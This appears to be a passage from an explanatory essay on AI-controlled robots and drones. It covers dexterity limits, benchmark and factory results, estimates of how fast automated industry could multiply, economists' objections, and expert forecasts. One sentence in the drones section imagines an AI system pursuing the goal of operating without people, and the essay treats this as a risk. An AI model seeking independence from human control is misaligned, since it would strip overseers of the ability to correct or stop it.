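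The match experiment also provides some evidence against Brooks's argument, since the woman did light the match, in about half a minute, without having had time to learn to work without touch. A reader of Brooks's article also pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that she is a law clerk, and that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing demands. Another reader suggested that machines could make up for touch with other sensors, such as ultrasound or infrared. Brooks did not object, and said the argument was aimed at training with ordinary cameras alone.

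That makes the argument narrower than its title suggests. Some developers have already added touch sensors, and Amazon advertises its warehouse arm Vulcan as having a sense of touch. Brooks is also arguing specifically against the idea of a humanoid that can take over any manual job without changes to the workplace, whereas Binder expects the workplace to change. They could both be right if humanoids stayed clumsy while factories filled up with wheeled machines, grippers and tools mounted on arms. Brooks predicts something close to this. He has long experience, but he also has a commercial interest in the prediction because he runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots.

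Results from July 2026 support Brooks's view that fingers are hard for robots. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports DeepMind's own figures for a humanoid with dexterous, many-fingered hands. It unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in in 36%, perhaps because that requires lining up the threads. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and completed a dustpan task in 32%. On the easier job of general picking and placing, a pair of arms with simple grippers scored 74%.

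The next version, announced that November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), improved success rates by as much as 100% on some tasks. If that means they doubled, a task that had worked 36% of the time would still fail 28% of the time. But such a large improvement in four months is hard to reconcile with the idea that present methods have stopped making progress.

### Too little data

Developers of language models found most of their training text already on the internet, but nobody had been recording physical work in a form that robots could use. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) compares the 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used for one of Meta's language models with the roughly one million episodes in the largest robot datasets. An episode records one full attempt at a task, so it contains much more than a token. Even if each episode counted as 10,000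 tokens, the language model would have had 1,500 times as much data.

Simulation can supply more data, but the Stanford review warns that simulators often miss the complexity of real environments and favour situations their designers have prepared for. Developers still need a lot of real data to check the simulators.

A better reply is that robots may need less data than the comparison implies. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, trained a model on data from around 104 homes. The model could then tidy bedrooms in homes it had never encountered nearly as well as a model trained in those homes, although it often failed on the first try. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) count this among the few convincing cases of a robot applying what it has learned to new places and objects.

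More capable AI could also reduce the need for robot recordings by building better simulators, generating practice material or learning from fewer examples. A person can learn to drive in tens of hours. If AGI could learn that quickly, a shortage of recordings would slow it down only briefly. Today's systems can't, so the shortage is a serious obstacle now, but it is a poor reason to think robots will always be clumsy.

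### Reliability and speed

A robot that looks impressive in a short video can still be useless in a factory. Rivière and Denain collected success rates and speeds for particular tasks, mostly from the robotics companies themselves. The warehouse figure comes from interviews with roboticists.

| Task | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods in a warehouse | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | Close to human |
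| Folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | About 60% of human speed |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | About 95% | About four times slower than a worker |
| Folding jeans | 75% | At least ten times slower |
| A set of difficult chores, including unlocking a door with a key | About 52% on average | About five times slower with the key |

The first two jobs involve simple actions in places that people can arrange around the robot. Robots perform worse as the objects become more varied and the movements more delicate. In most of the demonstrations that Rivière and Denain reviewed, developers had trained the robot for the specific task and setting, so a robot that can turn one key may be unable to turn another.

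Small failure rates add up over a long job. If a job has 20 steps and each works 96% of the time, the robot finishes without a mistake only 44% of the time. At 99.9% a step, it does so 98% of the time. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again can do much better, and planning models are learning to check whether a step has worked. Better reasoning could therefore make robots more reliable even if their hands stayed the same, though it would not help much with mistakes that can't be undone, such as dropping a glass.

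Rivière and Denain think speed is less of an obstacle because a robot can work 20 hours a day, but the longer hours only partly make up for slow work. In 20 hours, a robot three times slower than a person would do about 6.7 hours' worth of human work, slightly less than one shift, and a robot ten times slower would do two hours' worth. At either speed, a robot would take considerably longer to pay for itself than the six weeks Binder estimated.

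### Batteries and falls

The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge, and so do most long-endurance flying drones. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on rough ground. More intelligent software can save some energy by planning better routes, but it can't make a battery hold more. Battery life hardly matters in a factory, where a robot can run from a cable or swap batteries. An army far from a power supply would have a harder time, because people or machines would need to deliver charged batteries under fire.

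Walking also makes current humanoids dangerous to people nearby. They stay upright by using powerful motors to correct each wobble, and when one falls, its metal limbs can hit someone very hard. Brooks advises people to keep at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. Small robots are a poor guide to the danger, because doubling a robot's height, width and depth makes it about eight times as heavy, and the energy in its movements rises at least as much.

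Factories can put humanoids behind barriers, as they have long done with other robots, or give them wheels instead of legs. In a reply to Brooks, a commenter who appeared to speak for the robot maker Agility Robotics described a two-year plan for a machine that could safely leave its enclosure. Safety around people is essential for a care robot but might matter much less to an army that wants a machine to enter an enemy trench.

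### Tests from 2026

The most practical of the recent tests took place at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids, made by the American company Apptronik, took loose metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them. One Gemini model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept.

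According to ifeng's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, the companies did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long each took or how fast the line was moving. If they made only 25 attempts, a score of 96% would mean a single failure, and the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that the model improved greatly after a few weeks of additional training and lost little performance when it moved to the real line.

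If so, a learned controller can keep working when it is moved from a test site to a factory, which is a significant step. But the robots handled a known kind of part in a known place after weeks of preparation. Nobody has reported how they would do with unfamiliar parts in another company's plant.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tested whether general language models could control a robot. It let each model practise before using a simulated Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, to perform ten household and industrial tasks. A high score would be good evidence for Binder's view that general intelligence transfers to physical work. It would be weaker evidence that the models could work in unfamiliar places, because they had practised and because a simulator leaves out much of the friction, wear and clutter of a real building.

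In July, Berman and colleagues reported that the success of several language models at controlling a robot depended heavily on how they were connected to it. When the models had to direct a simulated robot arm themselves, the best completed only 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks. They did far better when they could supervise a VLA model already trained to move the arm. The VLA model did better still alone on these familiar tasks, since the language models sometimes overruled it wrongly. But the strongest language models helped on three new tasks that the VLA model had never completed by itself.

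The same researchers tried a real four-legged robot in an office. None of the models they tested guided it through a full lap of the hallways using vision alone. One steered it towards a table's reflection in a glass door. Another classified a rubbish bin as safely to one side, then walked the robot into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. Better models are now available, but the office was ordinary, and the simulated tests contained nothing quite like the glass door.

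To test whether poor visual perception explained some of these mistakes, Berman and colleagues replaced the camera images with written descriptions of the scene. Older versions of Anthropic's Claude did better with the descriptions, which suggests they had trouble reading exact positions from a picture. Two newer versions, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, did slightly worse, so they were getting information from the images that the descriptions left out. Giving models more time to reason made little difference in most of the tests.

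A model that occasionally misreads a picture could be bad at controlling a robot that must look at the world many times a minute, although the robot can look again from another angle. Part of the difficulty seems to be judging position. A pointer that gave the distance to an object raised the strongest model's success rate on ten robot-arm tasks from 6% to 32%, whereas a depth map made little difference. A compass helped the simulated four-legged robot. Developers can add cheap aids like these without waiting for AGI, but someone has to work out which ones a machine needs.

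None of these tests shows a robot entering an unfamiliar building and doing whatever work it finds there. The better evidence for that still comes from Physical Intelligence's robots, which tidied and folded laundry in homes that were new to them, but both tasks are slow and tolerate mistakes.

### Why drones can be ready first

Robot navigation is far ahead of manipulation, and Rivière and Denain give its greater tolerance for error as one reason. Being ten centimetres off course rarely matters when a robot is crossing a room, but it does when the robot is reaching for a glass. Drones also have no contact forces to manage until they land, and flight skills learned in simulation transfer to the real world more reliably than manipulation skills do.

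Drones are also simpler to control than humanoid robots. An ordinary quadcopter steers by changing the speed of its four propellers. The Unitree G1 in Berman and colleagues' tests has 29 joints to coordinate, and the hand on Apollo 2 can move in 22 ways.

Autonomous flight has worked in some unfamiliar places. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made 72 flights on Mars, where it had to fly itself because radio signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. Commercial drones inspect boilers and mine shafts without satellite navigation, and others deliver food in a few American cities.

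War is harder than food delivery because an enemy hides, jams signals and shoots back, and telling a soldier from a civilian takes judgement as well as good cameras. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia couldn't get round a building. But an attack drone that flies into its target needs no dexterity when it arrives, and it doesn't need enough battery to return. An army may also accept a success rate of 60%, which would be far too low for a machine assembling cars, because it could launch more drones.

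The two kinds of machine may therefore mature years apart. Large numbers of drones that find their own targets could arrive while people still build, charge, arm and repair them. The dangers of using such weapons, including mass killing and faster escalation, don't depend on robots that can do everyday manual tasks. An AI system with the goal of operating without people would have to wait for such robots, or find people willing to do the work, because drones can't maintain a power station.

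The gap might also be short. If AGI arrived soon and Binder is right about control, the same system that improved the drones could learn to run grippers, cranes and assembly lines. The length of the gap would then depend mostly on how quickly people could build those machines.

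## How fast could robots and drones multiply if machines built them?

The world's robot population most recently doubled in six years, according to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. They estimate that the number could double in about a year if machines did all the work of making more machines, including mining, construction and power supply. If it continued for a decade, that rate would multiply the population by about 1,000, compared with about 3 at the recent rate.

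| Doubling time | Robots after ten years, starting from one million |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.02 billion |
| 2 years | 32 million |
| 3 years | 10 million |
| 6 years | 3.2 million |

Ten yearly doublings multiply the starting number by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. At the recent pace, ten years hold fewer than two doublings.

The one-year figure assumes full automation, meaning that machines can already do every job in the chain. A separate estimate by Binder makes the same assumption and comes out about the same. Neither estimate is evidence that full automation will happen.

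### Why factories don't multiply now

If a workshop with ten lathes and ten machinists adds ten more of each, its output doubles, which economists call constant returns to scale. If it buys the lathes but can't hire anyone, the new lathes stand idle for most of the day. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* points out that a country can turn its output into more machines but not into more workers. In a textbook model in which machines and buildings earn a third of national income, doubling them with the same workforce raises output by only about 26%.

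This is why rich countries don't put most of what they make into new factories. Binder notes that people consume about four-fifths of American output, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

If robots could do workers' jobs, the supply of workers would no longer limit production, because factories could build more robots. Those robots would build more factories, which would build still more robots. 80,000 Hours cites an Epoch AI model in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 make the whole economy grow by 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 years.

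Forethought describes a set of factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself. But together the factories must make every part they need. If they can't produce their own bearings or computer chips, people must supply them, and the number of people limits growth again.

### From directed workers to tiny machines

Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human labour, which needs no new robots. Workers might wear cameras and microphones and take instructions from software trained on recordings of thousands of others doing the same job. The note multiplies three gains: workers become about twice as productive, organisations become about three times as productive, and the manual workforce doubles as AI takes over office jobs. That makes twelve, which the note rounds to a tenfold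 rise in physical output. According to an online summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, this could take only a few years.

Tenfold looks too high, and a twofold or threefold gain would be easier to defend. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts that gives the full version of Binder's calculation, cites American data showing that plants at the 90th percentile get about 50% more from their inputs than the average plant. Only about a third of the spread between strong and weak plants comes from things AI might fix, such as poor management. Forethought compares the average firm with a rarer kind of excellent firm, which explains part of the disagreement. But good firms also tend to hire good workers, so multiplying the gain from better firms by the gain from better workers counts some of the same advantage twice. And faster workers would still have to wait for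 equipment such as furnaces.

In the next stage, robots replace the workers and the factories become fully autonomous. Many of the early robots might be humanoids, because existing equipment suits human bodies, but specialised machines would probably replace them later. Growth could speed up, since halving the cost of a robot would double the rate at which robots multiply. Based on other industries, Forethought expects the cost to halve after the number of robots has doubled between one and five times.

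Suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the figure for the economy as a whole, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. However many more you add, the total never reaches six years. Factories can't double an unlimited number of times in six years, so some physical limit would have to stop the acceleration.

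The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble materials into almost anything. Small things tend to copy themselves faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days, and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought thinks doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. Living things show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but a fruit fly relies on food made by other organisms and can't build industrial equipment such as turbines. This stage is much more speculative than the other two, and the one-year estimate doesn't depend on it.

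### Two rough calculations

Forethought derives the one-year figure in two ways, both of which assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control the machines. One asks how long existing factories would take to produce equipment worth as much as themselves:

doubling time ≈ value of physical capital ÷ value added per year = $5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion ≈ 2.1 years

These 2022 figures for American manufacturing come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Value added is the value of the factories' output minus the cost of the materials and services they bought.

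The note prints both amounts in billions, which must be a mistake for trillions. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the bureau's data to put all private American equipment and structures at about $27 trillion. Manufacturing could plausibly hold $5.4 trillion, a fifth of that, but $5.4 billion would be only one part in 5,000. The mistake doesn't change the answer, because it affects both amounts equally. The note's summary table also inverts the division, though the worked example is correct.

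Simple division leaves out compounding. If each new machine immediately started making others, the same figures would give a doubling time of about 17 months. That time would be longer if the calculation included equipment wearing out and the cost of labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of the robots' labour, and better management by AI to make production two to four times faster, which brings the estimate down to a year or less.

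The other calculation asks how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought supposes that a robot does three times as much by working day and night, and twice as much again because AI directs it as well as the best workers direct themselves. Its work is then worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it pays for itself in:

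$100,000 ÷ $240,000 per year ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

Five months is too short (see note) because the price of a robot today covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If a factory's owner normally spreads that cost over ten years, but the robots must double in one, each year's robots have to cover ten times as much of the cost. Building factories in weeks instead of a year or two would also be very expensive, if it were possible at all.

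A two-year doubling time would mostly avoid these problems. Factory costs per robot would be five times higher, but in two years the robot would do $480,000 of work, nearly five times its price (six times, according to the note). Forethought therefore raises the estimate to between one and two years, then halves it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

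This second method depends heavily on the robot's performance. A machine that worked 20 hours a day at a third of human speed, as some current robots might, would need two to three years to earn $100,000, even before the correction for new factories. Forethought gives this method less weight than the first, and its estimate varies from "on the order of a year" in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years, so a doubling time of two years, at least, has precedents.

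### Counting every industry at once

Doubling a factory takes more electricity, steel and roads, and power stations take a lot of equipment to build. Binder accounts for these needs with US government input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. That is a good record, but the economy he was projecting still relied on human workers.

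The tables list what each industry needs to make its product. Making a car, for example, uses up steel and electricity, and also requires presses and buildings that gradually wear out. Binder replaces the workers in every industry with robots and computers, stops all household consumption, and puts all the remaining output into new capacity. The problem is then to find the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together without any running short of inputs.

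In a toy economy with one kind of machine, where every 100 machines make 70 new ones a year and 10 wear out, the stock grows at a rate of 60% a year. If new machines start work immediately, the stock doubles in about 14 months. The real calculation does this for hundreds of industries at once and gives a doubling time of roughly a year.

That doubling time gets longer as the assumptions become more realistic. The table converts the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* into doubling times, and each row adds an assumption to those above it.

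| What the calculation includes | Factories keep today's hours | Factories run round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Only about half of output reinvested | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Binder's statement that the economy would double in "well under two years" with construction delays holds up if people consume nothing beyond what production requires. Binder also says that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. Once the delays and higher resource costs are included, the table gives 26 months at best. After ten years, a million robots would become about 64 million if they doubled every 20 months, but about 25 million if they doubled every 26.

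Robot prices matter more than Binder's article suggests. In the series, making the robots ten times as expensive and the computing needs ten times as large lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at today's factory hours. The article says a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth.

The basic result holds beyond the United States. Less detailed tables for 16 rich countries give an average doubling time of 1.3 years with free labour, and Germany's is the slowest at 1.8 years. Designing factories for robots rather than people might shorten the doubling time further. These factories wouldn't need offices or driver's cabs, and they could use methods that companies gave up when wages rose. A steel mill from 1947, for example, employed many more workers than a modern one but needed less machinery for each ton of steel, which would be an advantage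 if labour were nearly free. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that changes like these would cut the doubling time to four to eight months, though Binder calls this part a "grab bag" of effects with their own uncertainties.

### The first few years

Even with full automation, the economy couldn't start by doubling every year, because it produces too few machine tools and too much of other things, such as restaurant meals. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the shift from today's mix of industries while keeping people's consumption at or above its present level. In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts so low. Electricity is already a large industry and is expensive to expand, so its first doubling takes about four or five years under the most plausible assumptions. The second takes roughly half as long.

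Robots are a small part of the economy and can grow faster than the whole. In the model, the number of robots rises from almost none to more than 20 million around the fourth year, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth if factories run round the clock. This is close to the path from one million to a billion in a decade. As a check, Binder cites an Epoch AI study of component suppliers, which found that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply.

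This model's timeline starts on the day machines can do everything, and nobody knows when that will be. The model also assumes that somebody directs investment towards growth from the start. Private investors would be slower because they would have to be convinced first. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses the term "automation breakaway" for the point at which the income of machines and AI covers their own maintenance and expansion. Before then, some of the money has to come from people's savings.

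### What if some jobs still need people?

Most published criticism by economists concerns the tasks that machines can't do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks "weak links". If a product takes ten steps and machines do nine of them instantly, production is still limited by how fast people do the tenth. In their model, total output stays finite even with an infinite supply of everything except the weak links.

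One study estimates how automation has affected American growth since 1950 and then simulates the future. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In a more extreme case, the entire economy automates the way the computer industry has. Growth then explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last tasks limiting output are automated.

This argument has a lot of historical support. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones observes that a desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, without making anyone 100 million times as productive. The measurements are weaker evidence, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a step they call "heroic".

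Critics have mostly objected to the use of the past as a guide. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) notes that new ideas in the model improve all tasks through a general process, whereas real companies would aim their research at whichever task was holding them up. The model also has no digital workers whose numbers can grow. The essay concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model" but doesn't offer one. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) says that Jones's fastest scenario has the economy growing by 13% a year in 2040, a rate that would double output in about six years. It predicts at least 30% instead, which would double output in less than three.

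The two sides also forecast different things. Jones and Tonetti forecast the value of everything people buy, including haircuts and medical care, while Binder forecasts physical output. Binder argues, correctly, that a shortage of doctors or babysitters wouldn't stop robots from building factories. A country's output of machines, including military robots, could therefore soar while its measured economic growth stayed modest. Weak links would prevent this only if they were somewhere in the machines' supply chain.

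If some tasks still needed people, Binder thinks they would cause only a limited delay. For example, if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then.

This seems too optimistic about retraining. The last tasks might well be ones that few people can do, such as repairing the machines that make advanced chips, which a laid-off driver couldn't learn in a few months. But even a fivefold expansion before the shortage would be a very large change.

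*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes the conditions under which human workers would remain essential permanently. If computing power stays finite, some vital physical tasks need only be very expensive to automate. If it grows without limit, at least one of those tasks must be impossible to automate at any price. The paper assumes that physical bottlenecks exist, so it doesn't show whether they do. Since people perform these tasks with ordinary bodies, it is hard to believe that any of them is impossible to automate at any price. It is much more plausible that some will be too expensive to automate for the next 20 years.

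Lack of practice data could also hold robots back. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), growth stays finite if an economy accumulates only data or only machines, but it can run away if each helps produce more of the other. Working robots would record data for later robots to learn from, so a data shortage might be worst at the beginning.

Binder accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but thinks their prediction amounts to saying that full automation won't happen, which is a claim more about technology than about economics. In Jones and Tonetti's extreme case, growth also explodes once machines can do everything, which is consistent with Binder's view.

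### Energy, minerals and chips

*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, objects that producing 30 times as much would take more of the resources we now use than the world has. It also calls sustaining even 3% annual growth a "herculean task" for an advanced economy. Binder partly agrees about resources, because building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal instead would wreck the climate.

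An economy that ran on electricity instead would grow more slowly. With expected 2030 costs and factories running round the clock, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a doubling time of about 1.4 years for nuclear power and 1.5 years for solar power with batteries, not counting construction delays. The solar figure is too low because it assumes only four hours of storage, which Binder agreed wasn't enough when a commenter on the series pointed it out. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that thin, short-lived solar panels could eventually take days, instead of about a year, to generate as much energy as was used to make them, but the design relies on materials that nobody yet produces on a large scale.

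Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. If energy capture doubled every year, it would reach that limit in less than 12 years, which is a reason to doubt that such a pace could last.

Most minerals look less restrictive. Mining is about 1% of American output, so even a large rise in its cost slows growth only slightly. Iron and aluminium are plentiful. Copper is harder to supply, because an economy ten times the present size would be mining ore with about 0.15% copper, compared with about 0.5% today. Below about 0.1%, the metal is bound within ordinary rock, and extracting it could take hundreds of times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, but motors would need to be about 1.3 times as large.

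Robots themselves wouldn't need much metal. A billion humanoids of 60 kilograms each would weigh 60 million tonnes. Factories make roughly 90 million cars each year, which together weigh more than twice as much, assuming 1.5 tonnes a car.

Chips are a more serious problem. Binder relies on a central estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain. Under that estimate, one server with eight advanced chips could control about 30 robots working non-stop. A billion robots would then need about 270 million of these chips, and the servers and their data centres would cost about $14 trillion. The plausible range for the brain estimate spans a factor of 10,000, so the number of chips needed could be far higher or lower.

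One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced chip production might be the main obstacle, because it is very complex and takes years to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that companies could make up for long construction times by starting more plants at once. Starting more plants works if money is the constraint, but less well if only a few suppliers can make the essential tools, and Binder admitted not having looked at the question in detail. Simple attack drones mostly avoid the problem, since they can find a target with a computer that costs a few hundred dollars.

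### Slow adoption, laws and customers

New technology usually takes years to spread. Binder argues that this can delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it, and that a few years hardly matter when the arrival of AGI is so hard to date. That is fair for a forecast, but the delay would matter to governments, because five years between the first capable robots and the first hundred million would give them time to see what was happening and pass laws.

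It is harder to say whether laws could stop the process. Binder expects any country that banned the robots to lose out to one that allowed them, and thinks that sooner or later "someone would say yes". Moorhouse, summarising an interview with Binder, says the yearly doubling holds even under heavy regulation. That may be true of safety and planning rules, which already add to the costs in the tables, but it wouldn't be true of a ban on selling the necessary equipment. A small country that allowed the robots would still need chips, machine tools and minerals from abroad, and the countries that make them could refuse to supply it. Binder's argument is much stronger for the United States or China, either of which could build most of the supply chain at home.

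Demand could also limit this growth. One commenter asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that states could pour unlimited resources into an arms race, or that rulers might want to remake the world to suit an ideology. The first objected that these were special cases, not how an economy normally works. Ordinary demand could absorb several doublings, since Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Beyond that, military competition is one of the few plausible reasons to keep expanding production at full speed.

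### Large numbers without an industrial explosion

Human workers could build many robots before machines took over. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world's car factories, if converted, could make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. A conversion on this scale has some precedent, since American car plants switched to making military aircraft during the Second World War. The estimate covers only the robots' bodies, which would be of little use without capable software and enough chips.

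Drone deliveries to Ukraine's defence purchasing agency are already growing quickly, at a rate in 2026 that would double them about every six months. People built these drones, and such fast growth is easier for a product that takes up a small part of the world's industry. But most attack drones fly only once, so production has to continue just to maintain the supply, whereas a robot that lasts for years adds to the stock.

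A government could therefore build a force of tens or even hundreds of millions of machines in factories that still employ people, if it were willing to pay and had software good enough to make the machines useful. Full automation would matter more later, if a country wanted billions of machines or wanted to keep replacing its losses after it had run out of workers.

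## What have experts predicted, and how have their forecasts fared?

Experts' forecasts of when machines will match people at work range from the early 2030s to the next century. Some of their earlier forecasts were too late and others too early. In 2016, AI researchers expected machines to need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, but machines did so in less than ten. The researchers also expected robots to fold laundry as quickly as a shop worker by 2022, which robots still can't do.

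Forecasts of AI capabilities, robot capabilities and the likelihood of a disaster need to be considered separately, because someone who predicts one of these well may predict the others poorly.

### When will AI match people?

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has led the best-known surveys. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, asking when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) repeated the question in a survey of 2,778 researchers, 1,714 of whom answered it.

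The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) and a panel of AI experts. For the survey in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked about AI that could do at least 90% of the tasks in every desk job better than a professional who outperforms 90% of their colleagues, for no more than five times the cost. The survey did not cover physical work.

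Anyone can make forecasts on the website Metaculus, which defines AGI in four parts, including a test of robotic skill. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports Metaculus users' average forecast.

| Who answered | When | Date with a 50% chance | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | May–June 2016 | 2061 | 10% chance by 2025 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 | 10% chance by 2027 |
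| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | 25% chance by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | 2033 | 25% chance by 2029 |

The researchers' forecast date moved by only one year between the 2016 survey and a similar one in 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT came out. The researchers seem to have been reacting to events rather than predicting them.

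The institute's date of 2050 is the median only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that such AI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The overall chance reaches 50% later, in about 2057, because 50% is 62.5% of 80%, and 62.5% falls midway between the dates for 50% and 75%. The 2057 date is rough because medians from different questions don't combine exactly.

Metaculus users expect AGI much sooner, even though their definition includes robotics. This may be partly because their definition doesn't require AI to carry out long projects, which makes it easier to meet. 80,000 Hours also suspects that the site's forecasters are unusually interested in AI. In 2020, their median forecast was that AGI was 50 years away. The predicted date has since moved closer, although it moved about two years later in the year before February 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting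 and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, finds that prediction markets and models based on computing power also point to the 2030s.

Roboticists have been slightly more cautious than AI experts. Toby Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked both groups when a computer would be able to do most professions at least as well as a typical person. Although this is an easier target than doing every task better and more cheaply, the roboticists' median was 2065, compared with 2061 for the AI experts. Horowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed AI researchers in late 2019, who gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do almost every human task by 2060.

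### When will robots do physical work?

The 2016 survey included three physical tasks. The researchers gave even odds that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker by early 2022, assemble any LEGO set by late 2024, and beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets by early 2028. Only about 30 people answered each question. For whole jobs, the researchers gave even odds of automation by 2027 for truck driving, 2031 for retail sales and 2053 for surgery.

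Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 thought a robot would probably be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house by about 2040, given a one-sentence instruction and the same information about the house as an electrician. The question was when one of the best-funded laboratories could make this work within a year if it chose to, so the forecast could come true long before any builder could buy such a robot.

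People who build robots are sceptical about humanoids in particular. At a robotics conference in China, about 3,000 attendees voted on whether humanoid robots would replace most human workers by 2050. About 80% said no before a staged debate, and 90% did afterwards. Because 2050 is more than two decades away, the result was more sceptical than the interviewer suggests in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, which describes it as a vote that robots would not replace workers "soon".

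Even so, the vote is weak evidence about what robots will be able to do. Someone who expected wheeled machines and robot arms to take most jobs could have voted no, because the question was about humanoids. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, who voted no, thinks people changed their minds mainly because the panellist Andra Keay pointed out that American unemployment had stayed fairly steady through the arrival of cars, computers and mobile phones. If she is right, people might find new work even after robots learned to do their old jobs. Another panellist argued that a humanoid would cost more than a human worker, especially in China. An army might accept that cost to avoid losing soldiers.

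Forecasts for particular jobs vary with how much the robot has to do alone. According to UnHerd, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has predicted that two-legged robots will begin doing useful work alongside human tradespeople by April 2028. Goldberg expects carpenters, plumbers and electricians to remain necessary for "a very long time". They could both be right, because a robot that can help a plumber by carrying pipes may still be far from able to do the plumber's job.

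Housework forecasts have a similar problem. A panel surveyed in 2020 and 2021 estimated that within ten years machines could take over 47% of the time people spend washing dishes. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, an online post that cites this result, calls the question confusing, and it is unclear how the question treats the dishwashers many people already own. The post also cites Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robots, who thinks a general-purpose household humanoid is about a decade away.

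Forecasts of robot production have recently been too low. Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026) reports that in January the bank expected Chinese companies to ship 14,000 humanoids in 2026, then raised its forecast to 28,000 and, in June, to 50,000. But Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) reports that real-world use grew only 10% in 2025, while production grew tenfold. Shipments are therefore a poor measure of how much work robots are doing.

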